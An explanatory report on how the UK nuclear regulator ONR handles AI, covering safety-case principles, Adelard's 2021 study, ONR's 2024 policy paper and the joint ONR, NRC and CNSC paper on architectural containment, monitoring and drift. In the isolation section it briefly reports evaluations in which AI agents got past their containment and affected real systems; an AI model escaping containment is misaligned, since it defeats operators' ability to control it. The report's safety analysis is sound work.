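# How the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation approaches artificial intelligence, and its 2024 joint paper with the US and Canadian regulators

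## British nuclear regulation and ONR's first study of AI, to 2023

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the United Kingdom's independent nuclear regulator. Parliament provided for it in the Energy Act 2013 and it was established in 2014, according to the UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022 full report* (2022). ONR regulates the safety of nuclear sites and the transport of radioactive material in Great Britain. It also regulates nuclear security and nuclear safeguards across the whole UK. Security means preventing theft and sabotage, including cyber attacks, and safeguards are the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The sites ONR licenses include power stations, fuel factories, reprocessing plants, waste stores and the yards that build and refuel nuclear submarines.

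Since about 2020 ONR has been working out what the companies on these sites should have to show before they use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the difficulty lies with machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The legal test is the same as for a valve or a crane, but the evidence needed to meet it is much harder to produce.

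### How goal-setting regulation works

British nuclear law mostly sets outcomes, and the company chooses how to achieve them and must justify its choice. Mark Foy, the chief nuclear inspector, described this arrangement as goal-setting and technology-neutral in ONR's *Approach to regulating innovation* (2020). The company is usually called the dutyholder, a term that in ONR's guides covers site licensees, reactor vendors and their supply chains. The licensee cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety, so if it buys an AI product from a software firm, it is still responsible for what the product does on its site.

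The dutyholder must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP), even when the risk is already low. Engineers more often say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which ONR treats as the same test. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), known as the SAPs, explains how to meet it. The dutyholder starts from relevant good practice, meaning the established standards and methods for the task, and meeting these is often enough. Where good practice is limited or does not fit, the dutyholder must keep adding safety measures until it can show that the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.

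All this goes into a safety case, the set of documents in which a licensee argues that a plant or activity is safe enough. ONR explains in its guide to safety cases that the standard site licence requires licensees to have arrangements for producing and reviewing these cases, and to justify any modification to an existing plant. Installing an AI system in a working reactor would be such a modification.

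ONR's inspectors then judge the case against the SAPs, using more detailed Technical Assessment Guides on particular subjects. The 2014 edition of the SAPs, lightly revised in 2020, is the relevant one for the events below; ONR has since put its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) out for consultation. Most of the principles are guidance, and a dutyholder may depart from them if it can demonstrate an equivalent outcome, though it should expect closer examination. Inspectors also scale their demands to the hazard, so an AI tool with little bearing on safety may be accepted on a fairly light case.

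### How a dutyholder justifies safety software

Reactor protection systems, or trip systems, are among the systems that face the heaviest regulatory scrutiny. Paul Tooley, chief control engineer at Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, told Power Technology that its protection software will monitor the reactors and shut them down rapidly if needed. At Sizewell B, the first British station with a computer-based protection system, each action requires votes from at least two of four redundant channels.

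Software of this kind fails because of mistakes in its specification or code rather than wear, and those mistakes can go unnoticed until conditions at the plant expose them. The regulator therefore wants evidence of how the software was developed as well as how it performs. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that in 1991 ONR's predecessor refused to consent to the operation of the Sizewell software until the operator had made an acceptable case, which included excellence of production, independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing.

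That demand survives as principle ESS.27, which ONR expands in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The justification has two parts, which engineers call legs:

- Production excellence. The developer followed current technical standards, ran a modern quality management system, and tested every function of the system, using people who had not specified or designed it.
- Independent confidence building. A team with no tie to the supplier checks the finished software, preferably by different methods, and also assesses the supplier's testing.

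Both legs must be sound, although extra strength in one can reduce the demands on the other. If the developer's process had a weakness, the dutyholder must compensate with work that targets it. If the independent team finds many faults, the dutyholder must correct them, review the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

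Hinkley Point C is now going through both legs. For the first, an inspector visited a test bay in Erlangen, Germany, in March 2024, where the supplier Framatome was testing the protection system. ONR (2024) reports that the inspector sampled staff qualifications, the tracing of requirements through to tests, the control of the test configuration and the results, and found the arrangements appropriate. For the second, the station hired the engineering firm Atkins. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) describes the job as a formal proof using MALPAS, an analysis tool earlier applied to Sizewell B, that must be complete before the station loads any fuel.

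ONR also limits the reliability that a dutyholder may claim for a computer-based system. Reliability is measured as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not act when the plant needs it. Without the ESS.27 treatment, the dutyholder should generally claim no better than about 0.3. With it, the best claim that a dutyholder can justify for a single system is 1 in 10,000. Where several different systems provide a function of the highest safety category and one of them is computer-based, at least one other should not be.

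Demonstrating the 1-in-10,000 figure with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails with probability *p* on each demand passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.0001, that probability falls to 0.01, the level needed for 99% confidence, when *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999, or roughly 46,050. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the demands that the real plant will make. Engineers can describe those demands fairly well for a trip system, because its inputs are a limited set of plant measurements and the specification gives the right response to each.

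### Adelard's study of 2021

ONR commissioned Adelard, a British consultancy that specialises in safety cases, to find out how far this scheme would apply to AI. Adelard finished the resulting ONR report, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (ONR-RRR-121), in June 2021.

In the near term, the consultants expected systems that advise operators, for example by detecting faint patterns in sensor readings that suggest equipment is coming under stress. They expected robots and autonomous vehicles for decommissioning to take longer, although a British research programme had already sent a robot to survey radiation in a disused laboratory at Sellafield without a human driver. In safeguards work, a trained system might count fuel assemblies or flag odd readings from tanks of nuclear liquid. Adelard mostly assumed that training would stop before a system went into service.

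Machine learning systems are difficult to test. A system that interprets camera images faces so many possible inputs that no test programme can sample them properly. Its outputs can also change abruptly between inputs that look almost alike, so success on two inputs is little evidence that the system will handle the inputs between them. Developers often turn to machine learning because the task is too messy to specify completely.

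Adelard then went through the SAPs. Principle FP.4 obliges dutyholders to demonstrate an effective understanding of their hazards, and it was unclear what that could mean for a system whose workings are opaque even to specialists. The consultants distinguished knowing why a system acted as it did from predicting what it will do, and judged neither feasible for most commercial AI products at the time. They therefore proposed three levels of understanding. At the lowest, the dutyholder knows how reliable the system is in its intended use, how it works in outline, and whether it continues to learn. The middle level adds detailed knowledge of the training data, so that the dutyholder can tell when the system is in conditions the data did not cover. For example, a rover that has never trained on snow should stay indoors when it snows. Only the top level requires someone to be able to explain individual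 decisions step by step. Adelard thought that most uses would not need full explanations, and drew a comparison with the fracture mechanics in existing safety cases, which few people who rely on those cases follow in detail.

Other principles ran into more specific problems:

- ERL.1, on reliability claims. Adequate evidence for a trained system would be largely statistical and would take more testing than for ordinary software. Even a reliable system could cause an accident by doing exactly what its specification required in a setting that nobody had foreseen.
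- SC.4, on the content of safety cases. The case must argue that risks are ALARP, and for software that argument usually rests on recognised standards. AI standards were immature. One for low-speed automated vehicles left out sensors that use machine learning and called for only about five tests.
- ESS.21, on avoiding complexity. The dutyholder would very likely have to explain why a simpler design without AI could not do the job.
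- ESS.15, on altering safety systems. Only controlled maintenance may change the logic or data of such a system, which sits badly with software that keeps learning in service. Adelard noted that ONR could simply not allow that kind.
- EHF.7, on user interfaces. Operators need clear information, including some idea of how far to trust the AI's output in the situation at hand.

Adelard thought AI might directly challenge only one human-factors principle, EHF.2. Under EHF.2, designers should minimise dependence on human action to keep a plant safe. This advice may rest on an assumption that engineered systems are more dependable than people, which is not necessarily true of machine learning. Keeping a person in charge might therefore be safer, but it would conflict with the principle as written.

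The most searching criticism concerned ESS.27. Adelard questioned how an independent team could completely check AI software with such a vast range of inputs, or check a specification that exists only implicitly in the training data. But it also found the two-legged approach unclear for conventional software. The two legs might be two full assessments, each sufficient alone; one full assessment and a second that probes its weak points; or one assessment of the process and another of the product. ONR's documents did not explain the reasoning behind the scheme, so Adelard found it hard to say what an equivalent for AI would have to achieve.

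Adelard concluded that the principles were strong but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and further rationale. In its April 2024 policy paper, ONR summarised this as a finding that its approach was "fundamentally sound". That is fair to the overall conclusion but slightly more favourable than the detailed findings, some of which interpretation alone would not address. Adelard also called the lack of guidance on training data a regulatory gap, and advised ONR to consider replacing the two legs with finer-grained arguments about the properties a system must have.

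### The recommendations and the first route map

Adelard recommended that ONR build a regulatory framework for AI on top of the SAPs, take an active part in research and trials so that industry and its own staff gained competence, develop a strategy for data and system architecture, and engage selectively with standards bodies.

For the framework, the consultants suggested grading each use of AI by how much it matters to safety and how much the system does by itself. They combined the two into "assurance challenge levels" from 1 to 4, offered only as an illustration.

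| Importance to safety | Advises an operator | Acts under supervision | Acts alone for part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Level 1: video feed with staff details added | Level 2 | Level 3: exploratory rover |
| Medium | Level 2: alert about unusual behaviour in process vessels | Level 3: system that picks which video feed an operator sees | Level 4: autonomous crane |
| High | Level 3: alarm for possible faults in the reactor core | Level 4: control system that needs approval for key decisions | Level 4: autonomous protection system |

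The architectural advice was probably the most practical. A guard or monitor built from conventional software can check the AI and move the whole system to a safe state when something looks wrong. Much of the safety argument then depends on a simpler component that engineers already know how to justify. This works only if a safe state exists; a robot, for example, can often stop. Designers would also need signals that reliably show when the AI is not working properly, and in 2021 finding them was still a research problem.

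The route map had three overlapping phases, covering the first one to two years, years one to five, and years three to ten. Adelard recommended starting with simple, less critical systems, mainly those that only give advice, and using that experience to move towards harder cases. ONR similarly proposed, in slides for an American audience, starting with applications that have no direct effect on safety. Adelard has since updated the map in *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026).

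### From the innovation strategy to the 2023 sandbox

ONR had taken some preparatory steps before the study. In its innovation strategy of September 2020, it promised an "Innovation Cell" where companies could discuss new ideas with inspectors without prejudice to later decisions. It also undertook to explore regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and industry work through a proposed use before any formal application. In March 2022 it set up an informal group on emerging technologies with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), as CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities* (2024) recounts.

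The sandbox followed in 2023, run jointly with the Environment Agency, which regulates the environmental side of nuclear sites in England. *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes how the two regulators tested mock safety cases for two uses of AI, plant maintenance and the control of robots in confined spaces. Their main finding was that an AI system's reliability is difficult to substantiate, so dutyholders need another way to establish its performance, such as meeting functional requirements, and should bring it into service in phases. By then ONR, the NRC and the CNSC were drafting a paper of shared principles.

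## April 2024: ONR states its position on AI

While the three regulators were drafting their paper, the British government asked ONR to explain its own approach. The government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation had proposed that existing regulators apply five principles within their own sectors, with no new AI regulator or general AI law. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *ONR publishes policy paper outlining its 'Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation'*, contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Act sets one legal framework for all sectors.

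In February 2024 ministers wrote to a first group of regulators and asked for an update on their approach to AI by 30 April (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach*, 2024). The letter to Ofcom, the communications regulator, let it decide the form and substance of its reply. ONR's request came from the Secretaries of State for Science, Innovation and Technology and for Work and Pensions, because the Department for Work and Pensions sponsored ONR at the time. ONR replied with a short policy paper, *ONR's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

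### The same principles for every technology

ONR mainly argued that its technology-neutral regime already covers AI, which "is subject to the same regulatory principles as any other technology". A dutyholder may use AI wherever it can justify doing so, and ONR did not list forbidden uses or create a separate approval for AI. It saw possible safety benefits in using AI to survey contaminated sites without sending people in, extract information about risks from plant data, and plan robot movements so that clean-up goes faster.

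ONR also expected dutyholders to apply concepts they already use for other safety systems. One is the hierarchy of control, in which a designer removes a hazard where possible before relying on protective equipment or procedures. Another is defence in depth, which uses several independent layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. A third is to provide an independent system that still works if the AI fails. A dutyholder can apply all three without knowing how the AI reaches its outputs.

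### The five principles

The government's principles are safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; accountability and governance; contestability and redress; and fairness. ONR addressed the first two together because it considers no claim about safety or security credible without explanation.

ONR restated that a dutyholder may delegate some governance tasks to its suppliers but remains legally accountable. It expects oversight to include self-assessment by departments, an independent internal team and outside reviewers. If ONR finds these arrangements inadequate, it may conclude that the dutyholder is failing to meet its SFAIRP duty or breaching its licence, and may take enforcement action.

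A dutyholder may struggle to meet this rule if a supplier will not disclose its training data or test results. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the report on its second sandbox, raises this intellectual property problem. It adds that few people in the nuclear sector yet have the skills to judge AI products, and advises dutyholders to settle these matters with suppliers early.

Under the redress principle, people affected by a harmful AI decision should, where appropriate, be able to contest it. ONR pointed to the routes it already ran. Workers and third parties can raise concerns, including that a company has failed to adopt AI. Whistleblowers can report workplace wrongdoing under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Third parties can complain about ONR's judgements on AI, and victims can ask it to review a decision not to prosecute. None of these routes lets people directly contest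 an AI system's decision, although few nuclear uses of AI would make decisions about individuals.

ONR did not expect AI in safety or security functions to discriminate unfairly or undermine legal rights, and it said it would keep the question under review. That expectation is more plausible for software that monitors pumps than for security systems. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, lists access control among the possible nuclear uses of computer vision, and mentions a facial recognition system tuned to refuse entry when a match is uncertain. If such a system refused some groups of staff more often than others, ONR would have a fairness problem.

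### How much a dutyholder must explain

ONR requires the explanation to be proportionate to the safety or security claim the dutyholder makes for the system. It gave two contrasting cases.

In the first, the AI runs in parallel with conventional measures that can control the risk effectively. The dutyholder then has to show only that a failure of the AI could not lead to a bad safety or security outcome. For example, a trained model might monitor vibration readings for signs of a failing pump while the ordinary alarms and trips stay in place. If the model misses a fault, the alarms still sound, so the safety argument depends on them and nobody has to explain the model's individual outputs.

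Even this case takes some work, because the AI could weaken the measures beside it. ONR warned in 2026 that operators who trust the model may check their instruments less carefully or lose the skill to manage without it. The conventional measure must also cover the mistakes that the AI is likely to make. In one waste-sorting design from the second sandbox, an AI system picks out certain items by sight and a gamma detector then verifies their radioactivity. On that description, the detector would catch items the AI picked wrongly, but the dutyholder would need a further argument about items the AI missed.

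In the second case, the AI performs a function critical to safety or security, and ONR expects a higher level of explanation. If the pump model alone decided when to shut down a reactor, the dutyholder would have to justify why the model recognises the conditions that need a shutdown, and what it does in conditions missing from its training data. ONR did not specify how much explanation any use of AI would need. Adelard had proposed three levels of understanding in 2021, but ONR did not adopt them in its policy paper.

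In both cases the dutyholder must understand what happens when the AI fails. ONR described a trade-off between constraining AI so tightly that it is no longer useful and recognising which failures a plant can tolerate. For example, a survey robot confined to a short, fenced route can do little harm, but it may not collect much useful information. If the robot can safely stop whenever it gets lost, the dutyholder can let it roam further.

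### AI at British nuclear sites

In April 2024 ONR was already regulating some early uses of AI, but it stated that nobody in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function. The statement did not cover defence sites, and ONR did not define "critical".

AI was in use for other work by then. Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear clean-up site, had said in its AI strategy that the technology was in use there, according to World Nuclear News' *Sellafield AI strategy 'to boost safety and speed up site remediation'*. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2024), published that October, noted good practice in AI and robotics at Sellafield.

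Progress since then appears to have been slow. In April 2026 ONR found only limited examples of AI in operational use, particularly in support of safety-related functions. This finding covered the industry internationally as well as in Britain, so it does not show whether the 2024 statement still holds for every British site.

Several British projects are still in development. At Oldbury, a former power station in south-west England, a robotic system will separate low-level from intermediate-level radioactive waste. World Nuclear News' *UK looks to robots to assist in waste management tasks* reports that the first phase, which runs to August 2027, will produce a working system in a non-radioactive environment. A demonstration on real waste will follow. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body behind the project, believes the technology could save hundreds of millions of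 pounds in storage and disposal. Another proposed system would use video of falling radioactive sludge to estimate how runny it is and advise an operator how far to fill a storage skip. Its developers had not yet built a training dataset when ONR reported on it in 2026.

### Does neutrality help a dutyholder?

Neutral principles help most where a task already has a measurable standard. Radiographers who inspect welds work to a target of detecting 90% of significant defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence. Two companies in the second sandbox, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the builder of Hinkley Point C, adopted the same target for an AI system that would make the first inspection. A developer could meet it with as few as 29 representative defects if the system found them all, because a system that detects only 90% of defects would find 29 in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. But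 manufacturers produce few defective welds, so a dutyholder may lack the examples it needs to train and test the system.

Many proposed uses have no such standard, so the SFAIRP test has no firm starting point. ONR and the Environment Agency acknowledged in 2023 that there was limited good practice for judging AI. In 2026 ONR still called this good practice "emerging" and noted that it had yet to be validated through extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. A company that wants to install a trained model must therefore build much of its argument from scratch.

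Adelard doubts that new standards alone will close this gap. AI developers work largely by experiment, their methods vary with the algorithm and the data, and any agreed practice may soon be out of date. Standards for conventional software also rely on developers finding and removing faults at each stage of development. With a trained model, engineers usually cannot trace a requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it, so a well-run process is weaker evidence that the product is sound.

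The independent checks are weaker for a similar reason, because the checkers can often do little more than test the trained model from outside. If they find an error, the developer cannot correct it in isolation, because retraining changes the model's behaviour on every input, is likely to introduce new errors and means repeating all the tests. The ESS.27 cycle of corrections and repeated checks might never end. Adelard was advising ONR, not stating ONR's policy, but its analysis is a strong reason to doubt that applying the same principles to AI gives it an equal chance of approval.

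ONR argues that a goal-setting regime copes better with missing standards than a rules-based one, which often has to wait for legislation and guidance to mature. Under a goal-setting regime, a dutyholder can make its own case. It can also add protective measures during commissioning and early operation, then relax some of them once it understands the risks. Proven methods may become good practice.

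ONR has tried to speed this up. By April 2024 it had steered industry-funded research on justifying AI in nuclear applications and advised the Institution of Engineering and Technology on guidance about AI in safety systems. It had also chaired a week-long International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting on AI in nuclear safety, with 67 participants from 25 countries.

This answer is convincing for AI that runs alongside conventional protection, since good practice for that protection already exists. It helps much less with AI that performs a critical function alone, because a dutyholder cannot gather the missing evidence by operating the system if it needs that evidence before the system can safely enter service.

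ONR also attributed some of the slow adoption to excessive caution. It wrote that some stakeholders have preconceived ideas about what a regulator will accept, so they choose overly conservative solutions or keep what they have, even when something new would work better. The second sandbox offers some support for this view, because its discussions led participants to explore more ambitious uses than industry had first proposed.

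The Nuclear Regulatory Review, led by John Fingleton, concluded in November 2025 that risk aversion and an emphasis on process over outcomes had held back the sector, as Nuclear Engineering International's *A catalyst for change* reports. In its corporate plan for 2026/27, ONR promised to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation", which suggests that dutyholders were partly right to see it as cautious. ONR now commits on its website to "actively encourage" the deployment of AI on licensed sites, which goes further than the 2024 paper.

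Uncertainty about the evidence gives companies good reason to be cautious too, since they bear the cost if a safety case fails. In January 2026 the Nuclear Institute, the profession's own body, was still calling for support on explainability and emerging policy (*Supporting nuclear professionals in the era of artificial intelligence*). Specific guidance would probably help these companies more than encouragement.

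### Promises for the following year

ONR considered itself already well aligned with the applicable government principles, but accepted that it had more to do. It promised to:

- publish new guidance for its inspectors on regulating AI
- run more sandboxes and expert panels, and hold informal "innovation cafés" for its own staff
- train inspectors through its academy when appropriate, and strengthen its specialist AI team
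- continue working with industry, academia and other regulators towards common positions on technical questions.

Only the guidance had a firm twelve-month deadline; ONR described its wider programme as work for the next year "and beyond". ONR had also commissioned a second phase of the research that Adelard began, due to start that month. This phase would cover AI in safety, physical security and cyber security, and ONR promised to publish the results. The joint paper with the NRC and CNSC was due later in 2024.

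## September 2024: the joint paper with the US and Canadian regulators

CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the paper ONR had promised with its American and Canadian counterparts, sets out only principles. In the disclaimer, they wrote that readers should not treat it as requirements or guidance, and that any future rules on AI would follow each agency's usual process. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others need not accept a similar use and may want to assess it for themselves. The three regulators still expected to harmonise their approaches as far as practicable.

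The paper therefore gives British dutyholders no new route to approval. If the NRC accepted an AI system at an American reactor, a British dutyholder could use the American evidence in its own safety case, but would still have to satisfy ONR that the risks at its own site were ALARP.

CNSC records that all three agencies released the paper on their websites on 5 September 2024, and NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same date. The signature page in ONR's copy shows that senior officials had signed it in August. John Tappert, acting director of the NRC's research office, signed on the 15th, Keith Dewar, CNSC's director of innovation and research, on the 16th, and Shane Turner, ONR's technical director, on the 27th. The principal authors were Kevin Lee of CNSC, Andrew White and Daniel Finnigan of ONR, and Matt Dennis of the NRC. Churchill's CNSC briefing *Cooperation on Artificial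 Intelligence* (2024) dates the working group to November 2022, so the paper took almost two years. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* describes the paper as the first set of principles on nuclear AI that regulators from different countries had produced together.

### The four-region model

The regulators sorted uses of AI into four regions, based on how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does without a person.

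| Region | Who makes the decision | Effect if the AI fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A person, with help from the AI | Little or none on safety or security | Tool that searches old maintenance records for an engineer |
| Two | The AI, with a human supervisor or none | Little or none on safety or security | Robot that cleans the floor of a non-radioactive store |
| Three | A person, with help from the AI | Possibly significant | Tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system |
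| Four | The AI, with a human supervisor or none | Possibly significant | AI-optimised control or protection of a reactor |

The examples for regions three and four come from the regulators, and the other two are illustrations.

The autonomy scale comes from the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which has four levels: insight, collaboration, operation and full autonomy. The joint paper merges them into two pairs. It also separates autonomy from consequence, so a tool that only advises people can still be a high-consequence one. The NRC's scale had mixed the two by describing the "insight" level as covering only uses that would not affect plant safety.

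The regulators distinguish autonomy from automation. A conventional trip system shuts down a reactor by itself, but it follows fixed rules, so they call it automation. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for or anticipated.

Regions three and four differ in whether a person can check the AI's output before it takes effect. Suppose an AI system calculates a new setting for a reactor trip. If engineers have a month to check the calculation, the system is in region three. If the AI changes the setting itself every few seconds, people don't have time to check each change, so the system is in region four, even if the trained model is identical. A dutyholder can sometimes move a system out of region four by slowing it down.

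The regulators did not specify how much time is enough. ONR's SAPs offer a rough benchmark, under which no human action should be necessary at a power reactor for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. By the same reasoning, designers should not rely on operators to catch an AI's mistakes during that time.

In region three, the dutyholder needs a robust way to verify outputs, because an unnoticed error could do serious harm. It could also affect several sites at once if they use the same tool. In region four, either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to contain its failures.

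A dutyholder can use the model to sort uses of AI, but not to measure their risk, and the regulators did not say how to measure it. They suggested that developers may have more flexibility in region one and should expect more scrutiny as failures become more serious. They did not specify particular evidence for any region.

### How a non-safety AI can raise a safety risk

An AI use that seems harmless may still affect safety. In the regulators' main example, an AI system analyses maintenance data from a nuclear power station's turbine plant and determines which maintenance jobs the operator can cut. The AI seems to belong in region one or two because the turbine is not a safety system. But with less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unnecessarily more often. These turbine trips can lead to reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the protection system.

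Suppose, for illustration, that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, ONR's limit for a single computer-based system. With one demand a year, it would fail on average once in 10,000 years. If the maintenance cuts raise the demands to three a year, it would fail on average once in about 3,300 years. The AI would have tripled the safety risk despite being classed as non-safety, even though the protection system is as reliable as before.

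The AI's predictions may even have been accurate. The developer may have trained it to find jobs that do little to prevent turbine damage, but left reactor trips out of the objective. Testing the model against maintenance records would not reveal the problem, so the dutyholder has to trace how the AI's recommendations affect the rest of the plant. ONR already expects this kind of analysis for control systems, whose faults should not cause excessive demands on safety systems.

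The regulators also listed three considerations that affect how a dutyholder should classify an AI tool: whether it could introduce a fault into the software, whether it could miss an existing fault, and whether someone can verify its output by other means.

### Why confidence has to come from the architecture

The joint paper's central argument is that evidence of an AI system's reliability is hard to obtain. CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Engineers cannot yet see clearly how an AI system's output follows from its inputs, so the causes of a failure are hard to find. Most AI systems have so many possible internal states that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance. Many also change while in service, so test results soon go out of date.

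The claim that no method exists is too strong if taken literally, because the statistical testing that ONR recommends for conventional software does not require knowledge of how the software works inside. The tests must resemble real demands, the system must start each test in an identical state, and the testers must have a reliable way to judge each result. A fixed model with a narrow task, such as finding defects in one type of weld, might meet these conditions, but a model that keeps learning between tests would not, nor would one that faces situations nobody can list in advance. The method also works only for systems that act on demand, so it cannot cover an AI that controls a plant continuously.

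Conventional software often lacks a firm reliability figure too. ONR cites an international standard for nuclear control systems that treats software reliability as usually qualitative. Evidence of careful development largely makes up for the missing figure in conventional software, but this evidence is much weaker for a trained model, so a dutyholder may have neither the figure nor the usual substitute for it.

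The problem was still open in 2026. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that engineers can adapt established reliability methods to AI, but only if they define what counts as a failure, state the operating conditions and document the evidence. An average benchmark score measures what a system can do but does not show how dependably it will perform over time.

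The regulators would have the dutyholder draw its confidence from the system around the AI. Suppose a conventional guard misses one in 1,000 of an AI's unsafe outputs. If the AI acts ten times a year, the dutyholder can assume that every output is unsafe and still expect at most 0.01 unsafe actions a year, so it doesn't need to know how reliable the AI is. This works less well when the AI acts more often. At 10,000 actions a year, the same assumption gives ten unsafe actions a year, so the dutyholder needs either a much better guard or some evidence of how often the AI goes wrong.

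The regulators described several ways to build such a system:

- Simple technology. Designers should use the simplest technology that suits the task, because they can analyse its failures more fully. They can use it to contain the AI's failures, or they may find that they do not need AI at all.
- Limits on inputs and outputs. A conventional system restricts what the AI can receive and what it can do. If every permitted output is safe, the AI's mistakes matter much less.
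- Isolation. Separate and diverse systems keep working when the AI fails, and the AI cannot interfere with them.
- Monitoring. The dutyholder tracks the AI's accuracy and error rates, watches for attempts to manipulate it, and monitors the plant itself.
- Modules. Several small components with defined jobs are easier to diagnose than one large model, and a fault in one need not affect the rest.

Output limits are probably the most useful of these, because they do not depend on detecting that the AI has gone wrong. For example, a conventional controller could reject any pump speed outside a range that engineers have already justified. The limits would also have to cover how quickly the speed changes, since a pump that is safe at every speed in the range may still be damaged if the AI keeps switching between speeds.

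Isolation has to be robust. Pan and colleagues cite cyber security evaluations in which AI agents got past their containment and affected real systems, although the testers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards. A simple model that reads pump vibrations poses much less of this risk than an agent that can use software tools.

The regulators considered attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data, and judged the security challenges to be at least as significant as those for existing software. They left out the danger that attackers might use AI to break into a nuclear site's computers. Churchill listed security among the possible subjects for a further paper.

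The architectural argument works best where a failure is tolerable or a conventional system can contain it. The regulators gave the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. An AI-controlled machine doing the work instead might damage the containment, but that risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in workers' radiation doses. The designers would still have to plan how to recover from a failure.

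The argument fails where no conventional system can intervene effectively. For example, an AI might diagnose an unusual accident and choose the response. A guard could block actions that are always dangerous, but if an action is right in one accident and wrong in another, the guard would have to diagnose the accident too, and it would no longer be simple. The regulators accepted that some high-consequence uses would be very hard to justify. They thought engineers might in time develop ways to verify AI for such uses, but would want a clear demonstration that those methods work.

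### Trust, complacency and handover

In region three a person acts as the guard, and a person is less reliably attentive than a conventional controller. Reactor operators currently have good reason to trust their instruments, because they can memorise the logic circuits and can usually spot a faulty reading by comparing it with another instrument. Many AI systems give operators little information about how an output came about.

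Operators may therefore distrust the AI and second-guess all its recommendations, which loses its benefits. They may also trust it completely and stop checking. The regulators warned that this complacency can develop because the system usually works well, so better performance may make the human check worse. If an operator reviews one recommendation a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, they will meet an error about once every three years. By then the review may be a formality, in which case a system that the dutyholder placed in region three is in effect running in region four.

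The regulators suggested training, conventional software guardrails, displays of the AI's uncertainty, and alarms for questionable performance. The displays help only if the uncertainty they show rises when the AI is likely to be wrong.

Taking control back from an AI is also difficult. For example, an AI might have been adjusting the water supply to a steam generator for several hours when a sensor fails and the operator has to take over. The operator must work out what the AI was doing, decide which readings to trust and choose the next action before the water level gets too high or too low. CNSC, ONR and NRC advised designers to decide in advance how the operator or the AI will recognise the need for intervention, how control will be transferred, and when the AI may resume control. The regulators did not propose a minimum time for the handover or a test for the arrangements.

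Operators also need to keep the skills to take over from the AI. The regulators recommended that dutyholders consider minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists, and training programmes that they can adapt as the AI changes. Dutyholders should also monitor whether the AI's decisions remain consistent with their own safety priorities. If the decisions do not, dutyholders may have to adjust the model or give the task back to people.

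### Drift and retraining

An AI system can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. The regulators distinguished data drift, in which the training data no longer represents the data the system receives, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the process it is meant to describe. For example, replacing a pump's vibration sensors with ones that give slightly different readings would cause data drift, while rebuilding the pump so that the same vibration no longer indicated the same fault would cause model drift.

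Automated monitoring can help detect both. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, but the new version may fit its training data too closely or pick up new biases. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers document every change to a model, its instructions or its software tools, and retest whatever the change affects. For a dutyholder that retrains often, this could become a large and permanent burden.

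A model may also meet conditions that its developers never included. NRC staff encountered this problem when they built a fault-detection system for the recirculation pumps of a simulated boiling water reactor (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025, *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor*). They trained one model on about four hours of normal operation to recognise departures from it. They trained a second to identify six pump faults, using 500 simulated examples of each. Together the models performed well at detecting when a fault began and identifying its cause.

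The staff then added a fault that was not in the original plan, a leaking heat exchanger tube, and both models performed worse. The seven plant readings the team had chosen did not contain enough information to characterise the leak. Further tests on the six original faults would not have exposed this weakness, and retraining on the same seven readings would probably not have fixed it. The study used only simulated data, so it does not show how often the chosen readings would lack necessary information at a working plant.

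Reusing a model in a new place can create the same problem. The regulators imagined a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role. An operator might want to install it in a room of safety equipment, where the lighting, layout and likely fires could all be different. The operator should check the limits of the original training before relying on the system there.

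### Gap analysis and the missing standards

Since few suitable AI standards exist, the regulators recommended starting with conventional ones. Their example was an AI system that helps staff in a reactor control room make decisions. No standard covers this use specifically, but there are standards for control rooms, for software safety, and for classifying systems by their importance to safety. The operator would identify the most appropriate ones and then carry out a gap analysis to find the parts it cannot apply because of the AI's unusual features.

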